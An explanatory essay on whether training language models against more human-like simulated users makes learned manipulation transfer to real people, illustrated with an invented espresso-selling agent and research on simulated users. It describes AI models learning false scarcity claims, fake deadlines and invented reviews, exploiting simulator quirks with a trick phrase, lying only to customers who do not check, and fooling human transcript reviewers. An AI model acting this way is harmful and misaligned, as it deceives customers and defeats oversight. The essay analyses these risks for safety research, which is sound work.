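# Whether more human-like training partners make learned manipulation more transferable

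## Training language models against simulated users

A simulated user is a program that plays the human in a conversation so that developers can train or test the program it talks to. Both are now usually language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Simulated users predate these chatbots. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes one that picked a goal, kept a stack-like agenda, and talked to a system that had no access to the goal but had to help the simulator reach it. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the dominant method now is simply to instruct a ready-made assistant model to act as a person.

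Developers are also trying to make these simulated users more like people. This matters for safety because a model that learns to influence a simulated person may also influence real ones, honestly or dishonestly. More human-like partners could arguably make learned manipulation work better on people, or train it away.

### One round of training

A shop that wants an assistant to sell espresso machines might start with a language model that can already hold a conversation. It could then give the model a score of 1 if a simulated customer agrees to buy and 0 if not.

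The simulated customer opens the conversation with a request for a first machine that is easy to clean and costs under £300. The model and the customer then take turns replying until the customer buys or leaves, or the conversation reaches a limit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit at five exchanges. After the conversation receives a score, the training program adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored higher. This method, in which the model learns by holding whole conversations, is called multi-turn reinforcement learning.

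A common way of making the adjustment is group relative policy optimisation. The program runs several conversations from the same starting point, which come out differently because the model's replies vary by chance, and grades each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the score of conversation $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the shop runs four conversations and one ends in a sale. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the sale gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program then changes the model's internal numbers to make the messages in the successful conversation more likely in similar situations and the messages in the other three less likely. Over many rounds, this changes the model's policy, which is how it chooses what to say given the conversation so far.

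The reward for a sale doesn't distinguish between the reasons for it. If the model explained a machine's cleaning cycle correctly and also falsely claimed that only two machines remained in stock, training makes both messages more likely. Over many conversations, accidental associations should average out, leaving the model more likely to send the kinds of messages that tend to accompany a sale. Training on whole conversations is attractive because it can reward a remark in the second message for a sale in the sixth. This also calls for care, because *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate.

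The espresso shop is invented, but systems like it exist. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, a project involving the Chinese company Meituan, train a sales agent against simulated customers. Their score for a finished conversation is

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{conversion} - \beta \cdot \text{violations}$$

The conversion term is 1 if another language model, acting as judge, classifies the customer as intending to buy, and 0 otherwise. The violations term adds up penalties for prohibited terms and false promises. A developer can therefore penalize dishonesty, at least the kinds that the audit catches. Yang and colleagues still list manipulation of customers' preferences among the risks of their method.

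### The customer is part of the environment

In reinforcement learning the environment is whatever responds to the learner's actions. For a conversational model that is mostly the other party. Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's "transition function": given the conversation so far and the model's latest reply, the user determines what the conversation becomes next. Training then looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ with the highest expected score,

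$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\, u)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a conversation that the policy and the simulated user $u$ produce together. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, freeze $u$ and let only $\theta$ change, and this is the usual arrangement. But $u$ sits inside the expectation. Put a different customer there and the same scoring rule can favour different behaviour. A simulated customer that buys whenever it reads the word "warranty" will produce a model that talks about warranties.

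Training setups differ in how directly the simulated user determines the score. Suh and colleagues have separate judge models rate the conversation from 0 to 10, so their simulated user affects the score only by influencing the conversation. In the espresso shop, the customer's decision is the score. The training suite released with *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar persuasion exercise, in which the model succeeds by changing the simulated user's attitude. It can therefore earn points by exploiting any gap in that user's resistance.

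Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, warn that enough training will expose such gaps. If some strange message makes the simulator cooperate, reinforcement learning will tend to find it, even though no person would react that way. The espresso model might learn to write "the customer has now decided to buy", and the simulated customer might play along because it is a language model that tends to follow instructions. A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well only because the simulator has an oddity that people do not share.

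### Why developers do not train on people

Developers train language models against simulated users mostly because a model learning by trial and error needs more conversations than real people can practically provide. In the 2017 dialogue work, learning from scratch with real users was considered impractical. Human conversations are also expensive to collect and, as Phan and colleagues note, hard to reproduce. A simulated user needs only a little computing time, and the developer can restart the same conversation as often as they like.

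Suh and colleagues say one advantage of simulation is that it avoids the safety risks of exposing people to undertrained models. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise gives improving assistants before real users meet them as a main purpose. Training a sales agent on real people also carries a commercial risk, since each bad attempt may lose a customer.

Old transcripts are only a partial substitute. A transcript records how one customer answered what the seller actually wrote, but not how that customer would have answered a different message, and training consists of trying different messages. A simulator supplies guesses at the missing answers. Yang and colleagues recommend simulation for early exploration and high-risk cases but advise against letting it replace human feedback in the long run.

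### Three ways to build a simulated user

The cheapest kind of simulated user to build is a role-played simulator. The developer prompts an ordinary assistant model to act as a user, giving it a goal and perhaps some advice on manner. For example, one of Suh and colleagues' prompts includes "As a user, avoid being too detailed in your responses". This method needs no human data, but the model was trained to be helpful, which is poor preparation for playing a user.

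Persona conditioning adds a description of the person to play, which can cover manner or circumstances. Suh and colleagues draw their descriptions at random from a pool that includes an instruction to be impatient. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, gives simulated customers of a Chinese matchmaking service the demographic profiles of real ones, including a child's education and the parent's housing. Neither an instruction to be impatient nor a demographic profile specifies how easily the person gives in to a sales pitch, so the underlying model has to supply that.

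A fine-tuned simulator learns from what real people wrote or chose. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces "user language models", which are simulators of this kind. Suh and colleagues apply the same method to WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with chatbots, training the model to predict a person's next message from the conversation so far. Phan and colleagues add people's own reports of why they sent a message and how they took the reply, because ordinary logs generally lack this information. What a fine-tuned simulator can learn depends on its data, and conversations in which people ask a chatbot for help with an essay may reveal little about how they treat a salesman.

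Yang and colleagues both fine-tune their simulated customers on 10,000 samples of real sales interactions and give them personas, such as "price-sensitive" or "skeptical".

### Persuasion and manipulation

A good sales assistant is supposed to change people's minds, so we need to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction but puts more weight on whether people fully understand how someone is influencing them.

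Here, manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. A salesperson who says "This one has a removable tray, so it takes a minute to clean" is giving a reason, because the customer can check the tray. Telling the customer there are "only two left" when the warehouse is full is manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds no agreed definition of manipulation. It sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Nagging is a difficult case for the first two, since it hides nothing and need not involve any falsehood. A model that asks for the order nine times bypasses a customer's judgement if the customer gives in from weariness, but whether three or four requests would do so is debatable.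 El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because real attempts mix them. In their example, a fitness coach cites health research and also shames the client. Any count of "manipulative" messages therefore depends partly on how the people counting define manipulation.

A model can learn to manipulate even if nobody at the shop wants it to. Carroll and colleagues informally define a training incentive for a behaviour as existing when the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. If false claims of scarcity help sell espresso machines to the simulated customer, the model has a training incentive to make them. It may still never learn to do so, because it never tries or because training stops too early.

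A manipulative tactic may not work, however often a model uses it. The espresso model, for example, could lie about stock in every conversation without influencing any users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to it.

### Transfer

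Transfer is how much of the effect a policy gained against its training partner persists against another partner, above all a human. Write $V(\pi, x)$ for the share of conversations with partner $x$ that end in a sale under policy $\pi$. With $\pi_0$ the model before training, $\pi_1$ the model after it, $s$ the simulated customer and $h$ real customers, one natural measure is

$$T = \frac{V(\pi_1, h) - V(\pi_0, h)}{V(\pi_1, s) - V(\pi_0, s)}$$

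Suppose training raises the sales rate with the simulated customer from 20% to 60%, and with real customers from 10% to 14%. Then $T$ is 4/40, or 0.1, meaning a tenth of the gain carries over to real customers. A tactic that works only on the simulated customer has a $T$ of zero, or below zero if it puts real customers off.

This number reflects everything the policy learned, good and bad. The four extra points might come from clearer answers about cleaning, the lie about stock, or both. Measuring the lie's contribution requires comparing how real people respond with and without it. High transfer alone is not evidence of manipulation, and the policy can keep repeating a false claim to people without the claim influencing them.

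Trials with people are slow, so developers often run a cross-simulator test instead, which tests the policy on simulated users it did not train with. This can expose tricks that depend on one simulator's quirks. The test is weaker when the simulators are built on similar assistant models, since they may well have the same weaknesses.

### Realism of what?

"More realistic" can mean at least three things, and evidence about simulated users often concerns only one of them.

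- **Realism of wording** is how closely the messages read like a person's: "whats the warranty on this" instead of a courteous paragraph with every requirement in order.
- **Realism of response** is how closely beliefs and choices move as a person's would under the same treatment: when the price turns out to be £200 over budget, simulated customers drop out about as often as real ones.
- **Realism of consequences** is whether the simulated user later finds out, remembers and acts on how the model treated it: the customer who hurried to buy one of the "last two" machines sees a shelf of them the following week, returns the purchase and doubts the shop's next claim.

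A simulator can sound human without making decisions like a human. Chen calls these two qualities "communicative fidelity" and "decision fidelity". Decision fidelity requires that, given the same conversation so far, simulated and real customers are equally likely to be resisting, considering, deciding and so on. This should hold separately for people who eventually bought and those who did not, because otherwise a simulator that makes buyers too reluctant and non-buyers too keen could look right on average. Some designs rule out decision fidelity from the start. For example, a simulated user instructed to buy a flight can't decide not to travel.

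Consequences are harder to include, because the espresso model's training conversation ends at the sale and the shelf full of machines comes a week later. The developer has to either continue the conversation past the purchase or delay the score. A developer can also write the consequences into the scoring as a rule. *IB-RL* (2026) contains a scoring table for simulated telephone sales in which a false "lowest price" or manufactured urgency lowers the agent's trust score by 0.15, while verifiable evidence raises it by 0.07. This discourages lying, but it overestimates how well people detect lies, because the penalty applies even when a real customer wouldn't discover that the claim was false. Many never would, so a fully realistic simulated customer would sometimes stay fooled.

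### The question

An experiment could train the same language model twice, with the same scoring rule and training procedure, once against a less human-like simulated user and once against a more human-like one. Researchers could then have both resulting policies talk to real people and compare how much their manipulative tactics influence those people. The result may depend on whether the developer improved the simulated user's wording, its responses or the consequences it can impose.

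## The two arguments about realism and manipulation

The argument that more human-like simulated users make learned manipulation more dangerous has five steps:

1. Training makes a model more likely to do whatever scores best with its simulated user.
2. With a crude simulated user, what scores best is often a simulator exploit, which does not work on people.
3. Making the simulated user respond more like a person takes away the reward for these exploits.
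4. The tactics that still score well are then ones that also work on people.
5. Some of the tactics that work on people are manipulative.

This is the transfer argument. If it's right, a developer who makes the simulated user more realistic may end up with a model that manipulates people successfully instead of one that has learned nonsense.

Lin and Tomlin take the first two steps of the argument when they warn about simulator exploits. They don't draw the conclusion about manipulation, and they see more realistic simulated users as the remedy for badly trained assistants.

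Kumar and Garrabrant come closer to the conclusion in a 2019 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They warn that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", because a system with a good psychological model of people can predict what mistakes they might make and how they would respond to different behaviour. But they were writing about artificial general intelligence that contains a model of human preferences, not about training partners. A sales model trained against a realistic customer may have learned only the habits that the customer rewarded, without any model of human psychology.

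### Three ways to sell an espresso machine

Suppose the espresso model from the previous section has three tactics. It can write the trick phrase "the customer has now decided to buy", invent a deadline for a discount, or explain honestly why a machine suits the customer. The success rates below are hypothetical.

| Tactic | Crude simulated user | Simulated user with human-like responses | People |
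|---|---|---|---|
| Trick phrase | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| False deadline | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Honest case | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Training against the crude simulated user favours the trick phrase, which persuades 2% of people to buy and puzzles the rest, whereas training against the more human-like one favours the false deadline, which deceives people as often as it deceived that simulated user.

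If the model began by making the honest case every time, training with the crude simulated user raises its success in simulation from 0.60 to 0.95 but lowers its success with people from 0.40 to 0.02, so transfer is about −1.1. Training with the human-like simulated user raises both rates from 0.40 to 0.45, so transfer is 1.

The lie's advantage is only five percentage points, so training might miss it. A developer would need about 780 conversations with each tactic before the expected gap was twice its standard error.

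### Holes in the simulated user

Lin and Tomlin's own example of a hole is also a simulated shopper looking for a first espresso machine. The shopper's instructions are to find something durable and easy to clean. It accepts any reasonable machine as soon as the shopping agent mentions good reviews, because the instructions give it no reason to refuse. Real shoppers imagine scrubbing the machine every week or chasing the manufacturer for a spare part, and then look at alternatives. An agent that trains with the simulated shopper never has to find out what the buyer cares about.

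A hole can therefore reward a trick that works only on the training partner, or leave a useful skill unrewarded. Lin and Tomlin write mostly about the unrewarded skills, and the first two columns below give some of their examples. They don't discuss how filling the holes would affect manipulation, but it could plausibly increase or reduce it.

| Hole in the simulated user | Skill the model fails to learn | Possible effect on manipulation of filling the hole |
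|---|---|---|
| Already knows the subject, and may correct a teacher's mistakes | Teaching people something new | More: a customer who knows nothing about pumps can't spot a false claim about them |
| Remembers everything | Communicating efficiently | More: a customer who forgets may miss a contradiction |
| Too eager to help | Working with reluctant people | Unclear: reluctance weakens honest arguments as well as tricks |
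| Has no consistent beliefs | Sharing useful information and getting people's agreement | Unclear: false reasons may change beliefs as well as true ones |
| Doesn't really want anything | Helping in more than basic ways | Less: a customer who dreads cleaning will check the claim about the tray |

The first two rows suggest that a more human-like partner isn't necessarily a harder target. A simulated customer built on a strong language model may have more information about espresso machines than most shoppers do. Limiting it to what a typical shopper knows makes it more realistic, but also easier to lie to.

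In *What Does It Take to Build a Human-Like User Simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) suggest giving simulated users limited memory, beliefs that change during the conversation, and human biases such as loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Most of these changes would make assistants more considerate. For example, an assistant that overloads a forgetful user with information would do badly. But a loss-averse customer is also likely to rush to meet a false deadline. Lin and Tomlin propose building simulated users with different cognitive biases, training an assistant against each, and comparing the assistants. This is close to the experiment needed to test the transfer argument, except that it doesn't test the assistants on people. They leave open how realistic a simulated user needs to be.

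More human-like wording may not fix any of these weaknesses. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user to write messages that a judge model could not distinguish from a real person's. In chats, human annotators picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time. The wording is impressively realistic, but that wouldn't stop a simulated customer from falling for the trick phrase.

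The same project gives a small example of the first step in the transfer argument. In early experiments, the simulated user learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than real ones, so Wang and colleagues capped the reward. They also warn that people could use such a simulator for impersonation and fraud, which is a separate danger because the simulated user itself would be doing the deceiving.

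### How accurate the simulated user has to be

Step 4 of the transfer argument has a short proof. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of tactic $a$ with the simulated user and $h(a)$ its success rate with people. Suppose the two rates differ by at most $e$ for every tactic. Let $\hat a$ be the tactic that does best in simulation, and $a^*$ the one that does best with people. Then

$$h(\hat a) \;\ge\; s(\hat a) - e \;\ge\; s(a^*) - e \;\ge\; h(a^*) - 2e$$

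The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no tactic beats $\hat a$ in simulation. So the tactic that training favours succeeds with people at a rate within $2e$ of the best available. If $e$ is 0.05 and the best tactic persuades 45% of people, the learned one persuades at least 35%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same factor of two for reinforcement learning in general.

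The proof applies equally to honest and dishonest tactics, so a more accurate simulated user makes both good explanations and good lies more likely to work on people. Phan and colleagues therefore caution that higher rewards do not guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion, where the model's objective may conflict with the user's interests.

Human reviewers may miss learned manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system that models its human judges to a student who studies past exam papers and whose marks improve faster than their knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned what sounds convincing to a human-like customer may also sound convincing to the employee who checks its transcripts.

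If simulated users respond to every tactic as people would, learned manipulation is guaranteed to transfer, but it can also transfer without that accuracy. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an assistant trained with imperfect simulated users learned useful ways of asking questions that carried over to people. For instance, real participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the simulated users' simple rule for impatience was not designed to capture. Manipulation could carry over in the same way. In the example, the crude simulated customer's response to the trick phrase is badly wrong, but its response to the false deadline is nearly right, so the false deadline could still work on real customers.

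The error $e$ covers a whole conversation, and Lobel and Parr show how quickly small errors in each reply can build up. If the simulated customer's probabilities for the next reply overlap by 95% with a real customer's at every turn, the probabilities of the resulting conversations may overlap by only 77% after five replies and 60% after ten. In the worst case $e$ is then 0.23 or 0.40, and at 0.40 the guarantee is only of coming within 0.80 of the best tactic, which is very weak. This calculation is pessimistic because real errors would partly cancel, but a simulated user can still look accurate one message at a time and be wrong about who buys.

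### Why a low average error is not enough

A developer might check a simulated user by measuring its average error over 1,000 tactics. Suppose it is exactly right about all of them except the trick phrase, where it gives 0.95 instead of 0.02. The average error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but training still strongly favors the trick phrase because it earns a high reward.

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020), a paper on planning with learned models, gives a more useful condition. The model must be accurate about good courses of action, but it can be more wrong about bad ones, in proportion to how bad they are. With people, the trick phrase is 0.43 worse than the false deadline, so a simulated user that is accurate about the deadline can overrate the trick phrase by up to 0.43 without making it the best tactic. For the honest case, the margin is only 0.05.

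So removing simulator exploits takes much less accuracy than comparing honesty and manipulation correctly. A simulated user that overrates the honest case by 0.03 and underrates the false deadline by 0.03 will train an honest model. The same errors in the opposite directions strengthen the incentive to lie. A developer who sees that the exploits are gone may have learned very little about which is happening.

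A formal result also gives reason to doubt that developers can remove every exploitable error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model of the world exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. When policies can vary continuously, as a language model's probabilities can, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, apart from trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies. However, many of these misrankings could be too small to matter, so better simulated users could still be useful.

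The same work gives a condition that guarantees misrankings stay below a chosen size. As a rule of thumb, when the number of steps that matter doubles, the developer has to cut the error per step to a quarter. This makes it harder to simulate the consequences of a lie, because they arrive late and require a longer simulation.

A cross-simulator test may not expose the remaining errors. Phan and colleagues ran such a test with a panel of nine simulators, and they warn that simulated users may share biases even when they come from different model families.

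### Why realistic partners might reward honesty

The opposing argument, called the honesty argument here, is that manipulation would not be among the best tactics against a realistic simulated user, even though what works on such a user tends to work on people. People sometimes notice when a salesman is manipulating them. They push back, walk out, complain to the manager, warn their friends and remember the shop. If a simulated user did all this, manipulation would score badly and training would favour honest persuasion.

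*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another Meituan project, comes close to it. The paper says that existing simulated users lack strategic thinking and so give in too easily to the agents that train against them. Its own simulated user reasons before each reply, tracks its trust, emotion, patience and participation, and has rules for when to hang up. Reinforcement learning then rewards the simulated user for recognising and countering traps.

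Zhang and colleagues tested *UserLM-R1* on 220 situations in which an agent used one of 11 adversarial strategies, including false urgency and appeals to money already spent. A judge model scored how strategically the simulated user responded. The larger version scored 74.5, while its base model scored 52.9 when it also reasoned before replying. Retail and hiring agents trained against *UserLM-R1* also performed better than agents trained against DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, especially with assertive customers on a tight budget. That improvement could come from better arguments or from subtler pressure.

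It's also unclear how human this resistance is. It comes from a scoring rubric that rewards "logical counterattacks", not from records of how often people fall for false urgency. Many real customers never counterattack. A simulated user that spots every trap might be less realistic than the easily manipulated one it replaces and still be safer to train against. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated users lack the lifelong memories that shape how people decide.

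The honesty argument works only if the simulated user resists manipulation more than it resists good reasons. If customers become suspicious of everything and all success rates halve, the false deadline still beats the honest case, by 0.225 to 0.20. Even with selective resistance, training will favour whatever manipulation the user fails to notice. If the user recognises false deadlines but believes invented reviews, training will reward the model for inventing reviews.

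### When honesty pays

Economists have studied the same problem with human sellers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a firm will supply the quality it promised if no court enforces the promise. They assume that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, which also fairly describes a model rewarded only for sales. They also assume that customers freely tell each other about any cheating and then stop buying from the firm that cheated.

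Even under these favourable conditions, the firm stays honest only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. A firm whose price only just covers its costs has no such profits to lose, so it cheats.

For the espresso model, let $v$ be the average reward from an honest conversation and $g$ the extra reward from lying. Let $d$ be the chance that the customer later discovers the lie and never buys again. Finally, let $\gamma$ be the weight of the next conversation relative to the present one, which is low if customers seldom return. The future honest sales to one customer are worth $\gamma v + \gamma^2 v + \dots$, or $\gamma v/(1-\gamma)$. Honesty pays when

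$$g < d \cdot \frac{\gamma v}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example $v$ is 0.40 and $g$ is 0.05, which gives these thresholds:

| Weight of the next conversation ($\gamma$) | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | None: lying pays even if discovery is certain |

A shop that sells coffee beans every fortnight might be in the first row. Espresso machines last for years, so a shop that sells only those is probably closer to the last row, unless disappointed customers put off other people. A poor product increases the incentive to lie. If an honest pitch succeeds only 5% of the time and a lie adds 20 percentage points, lying is still the better strategy at a $\gamma$ of 0.5, even if every customer finds out.

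For a model in training, $\gamma$ depends on the developer's training setup. If every conversation is scored separately and ends at the sale, $\gamma$ is zero, however loyal the shop's real customers are. A customer who catches the lie before paying can still leave, and the success rate already includes that. Anything the customer discovers afterwards has no effect on what the model learns. Short episodes therefore greatly weaken the honesty argument, even when the simulated customer is perfectly realistic.

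Discovery may also be rare. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which uses a game to study how users come to trust AI systems, finds that the burden of monitoring matters and that robust trust depends on several user strategies coexisting. But a mixture of careful and careless customers also creates an incentive for the model to learn to tell them apart and lie only to the careless ones.

Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more profitable when customers communicate poorly, when uninformed new customers keep arriving, and when customers forget. All three are true of real customers, so adding them would make a simulated population both more realistic and easier to exploit. In the formula, customers who discover a lie never forgive it, but some real customers return after an apology and a voucher, so the model loses less when they catch it lying.

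### How danger could rise and then fall

Return to the simulated customer with human-like responses, where the false deadline beats the honest case by 0.45 to 0.40. Suppose the developer extends the simulation by a week. The customer now has a 50% chance of discovering that the deadline was false, and each discovery takes 0.30 off the model's score. The false deadline is then worth

$$0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.30$$

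and the honest case wins.

The danger to people may therefore rise before it falls as simulated users become more realistic. A model trained with a crude simulated customer learns a trick that people ignore. When the customer's responses are more realistic, the model's best tactic is a lie that also works on people. Honesty becomes the best tactic once the simulation also includes the consequences of lying.

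The rise depends on the order in which the developer makes the improvements. If the developer first added consequences to the crude simulated customer, the trick phrase would still score highest, and improving the responses afterwards would take the model straight to honesty. If the developer instead blocked the trick phrase in the crude version, the honest case would win by 0.60 to 0.50, because this simulated customer happens to overrate honesty, but making its responses more realistic would bring the lie back. Developers will probably add consequences last because they are harder to simulate, and that order produces the rise.

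The fall depends on how often real people discover the lie. With a penalty of 0.30, honesty scores higher only if the chance of discovery is above one in six. If people actually discover one false deadline in ten, the lie scores 0.42 in a faithful simulation and training favours it. The developer could still set the discovery rate at 50%, which would make the model more honest but the simulated customer less realistic.

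### What each argument predicts

Both arguments imply that a model trained with human-like responses will influence people more than one trained on simulator exploits, so high transfer doesn't help decide between them. They differ on how the model gains its influence and on what happens when the simulated user can remember.

| Change or test | Transfer argument | Honesty argument |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes responses more human-like | The manipulation that the model learns works better on people | The model manipulates less, provided the simulated user resists manipulation more than good reasons |
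| The developer adds memory and later consequences | Little changes if discovery is rare | The model manipulates less |
| Researchers remove the false claims from the trained model's messages to people | It persuades noticeably fewer people | It persuades about as many |
| Some simulated users check claims and others don't | The model lies mainly to those who don't check | The checkers make lying unprofitable, unless the model can identify them |
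| The developer improves only the wording | Little changes | Little changes |

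## How today's simulated users differ from people

Both arguments concern what happens as simulated users become more like people, so it matters how large the gap is now. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough measurement in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in a test that normally uses a simulated one.

The test, τ-bench, measures how well an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Zhou and colleagues collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks, then had 31 simulated users attempt the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Most were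 role-played simulators, and four were models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour.

### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare features of the customer's messages. If a feature appears at rate $M$ in the simulator's messages and rate $H$ in people's, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, GPT-4o is polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%, which scores 48. GPT-4o writes three words or fewer in 1% of its messages and people do in 29%, which scores 7.

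The fifth score sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty, finds the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and subtracts it from 100. The sixth does the same with the ratings that customers give the agent afterwards. The simulator with the highest index was DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available Chinese model:

| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
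| Writing style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message contains | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

People score below 100 because the three groups of participants differed from one another.

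A high index is mainly evidence of realistic wording, since four of the six scores come from counting words and patterns in the messages. The index also compares overall rates, so a simulated customer could score well by getting angry as often as people do but at the wrong moments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the frustration score, which counts angry words whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The success-rate score is better evidence of how realistically simulated customers respond, but the agent in these conversations was trying to help the customer, not to sell anything.

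### An easy customer

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the role-played simulators, up to 77.8%. People tend to give a name and postcode and wait for the next question, while simulated customers use tidy sentences and volunteer everything the agent needs.

Simulated users are also much more forgiving than people. In one conversation, the agent pointed out that a booking was not for the trip the customer wanted to change. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. A person given the same task wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it.

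GPT-5.1 also rated the agent more generously than people did, by more than a full step on whether it seemed human (the options were "no", "partially" and "yes"). If a developer used such ratings as the training reward, the model would be rewarded for conversations that people found robotic. Using the automatic database check instead would not easily solve this, because people considered the conversation successful in 71% of the cases that the check marked as failures.

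More capable models were not reliably more faithful. The index rose within OpenAI's GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much stronger successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 61.7. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports a similar pattern and attributes it to assistant training, which teaches models to be cooperative and well organised.

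Prompting the model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. However, the share containing emotional words halved, and the share containing long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

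### Customers who lose interest

The τ-bench participants had instructions to book or return something, so the study can't show how customers lose interest. Chen studied this using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of the Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulated customer wrote its own version of the customer's next message. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a scale from resisting to deciding.

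The simulated versions of eventual buyers behaved nearly like the real ones, but the simulated non-buyers were much too interested. Resistance appeared in 13.5% of the simulated non-buyers' messages, compared with 25.1% of real non-buyers' messages, while 40.1% of the simulated messages showed them considering the offer, compared with 21.9% of the real ones. Real non-buyers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

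Chen also tried telling the simulated customer that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth, but mostly because the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant, which offset errors in the other direction. The simulator acted uninterested more often but was no better at matching which customers would be.

Rewarding the agent for keeping customers interested would greatly overvalue sales pressure. Rewarding only completed sales may be safer, because Chen's simulated customers rarely invented a decision to buy. But that result concerns single messages, and a customer who never leaves gives the agent more chances to close the sale.

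### Which arguments work

Simulated users also respond to different arguments than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, then say which replies changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply.

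The models agreed poorly with the real posters, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some were persuaded too often and others too rarely. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of real posters but only 24% of simulated ones, though there were only about 60 such replies. The models put too much weight on credentials and personal experience when these accompanied other appeals.

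If these differences hold up, training with simulated users that respond more like people would reward playing on a customer's guilt more and pretending to be a coffee expert less. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a cross-simulator test would miss the errors they share.

### Making simulated users more human-like

*Flipping the Dialogue* trains a model on the person's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model is given a short summary of what the person wanted, and it learns when to end the conversation. Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

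The fine-tuned simulator's wording is much closer to people's. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 3% for role-played GPT-4o and 90% for real people. The simulator also got much better at predicting when people would end a conversation, a modest gain in how realistically it responds.

Another test comes closer to measuring resistance to influence. In it, the assistant failed to answer a question and suggested a different topic. The fine-tuned simulator stuck to its original request 95% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 71% of the time. There is no corresponding figure for people, so the fine-tuned simulator could be more stubborn than a person would be.

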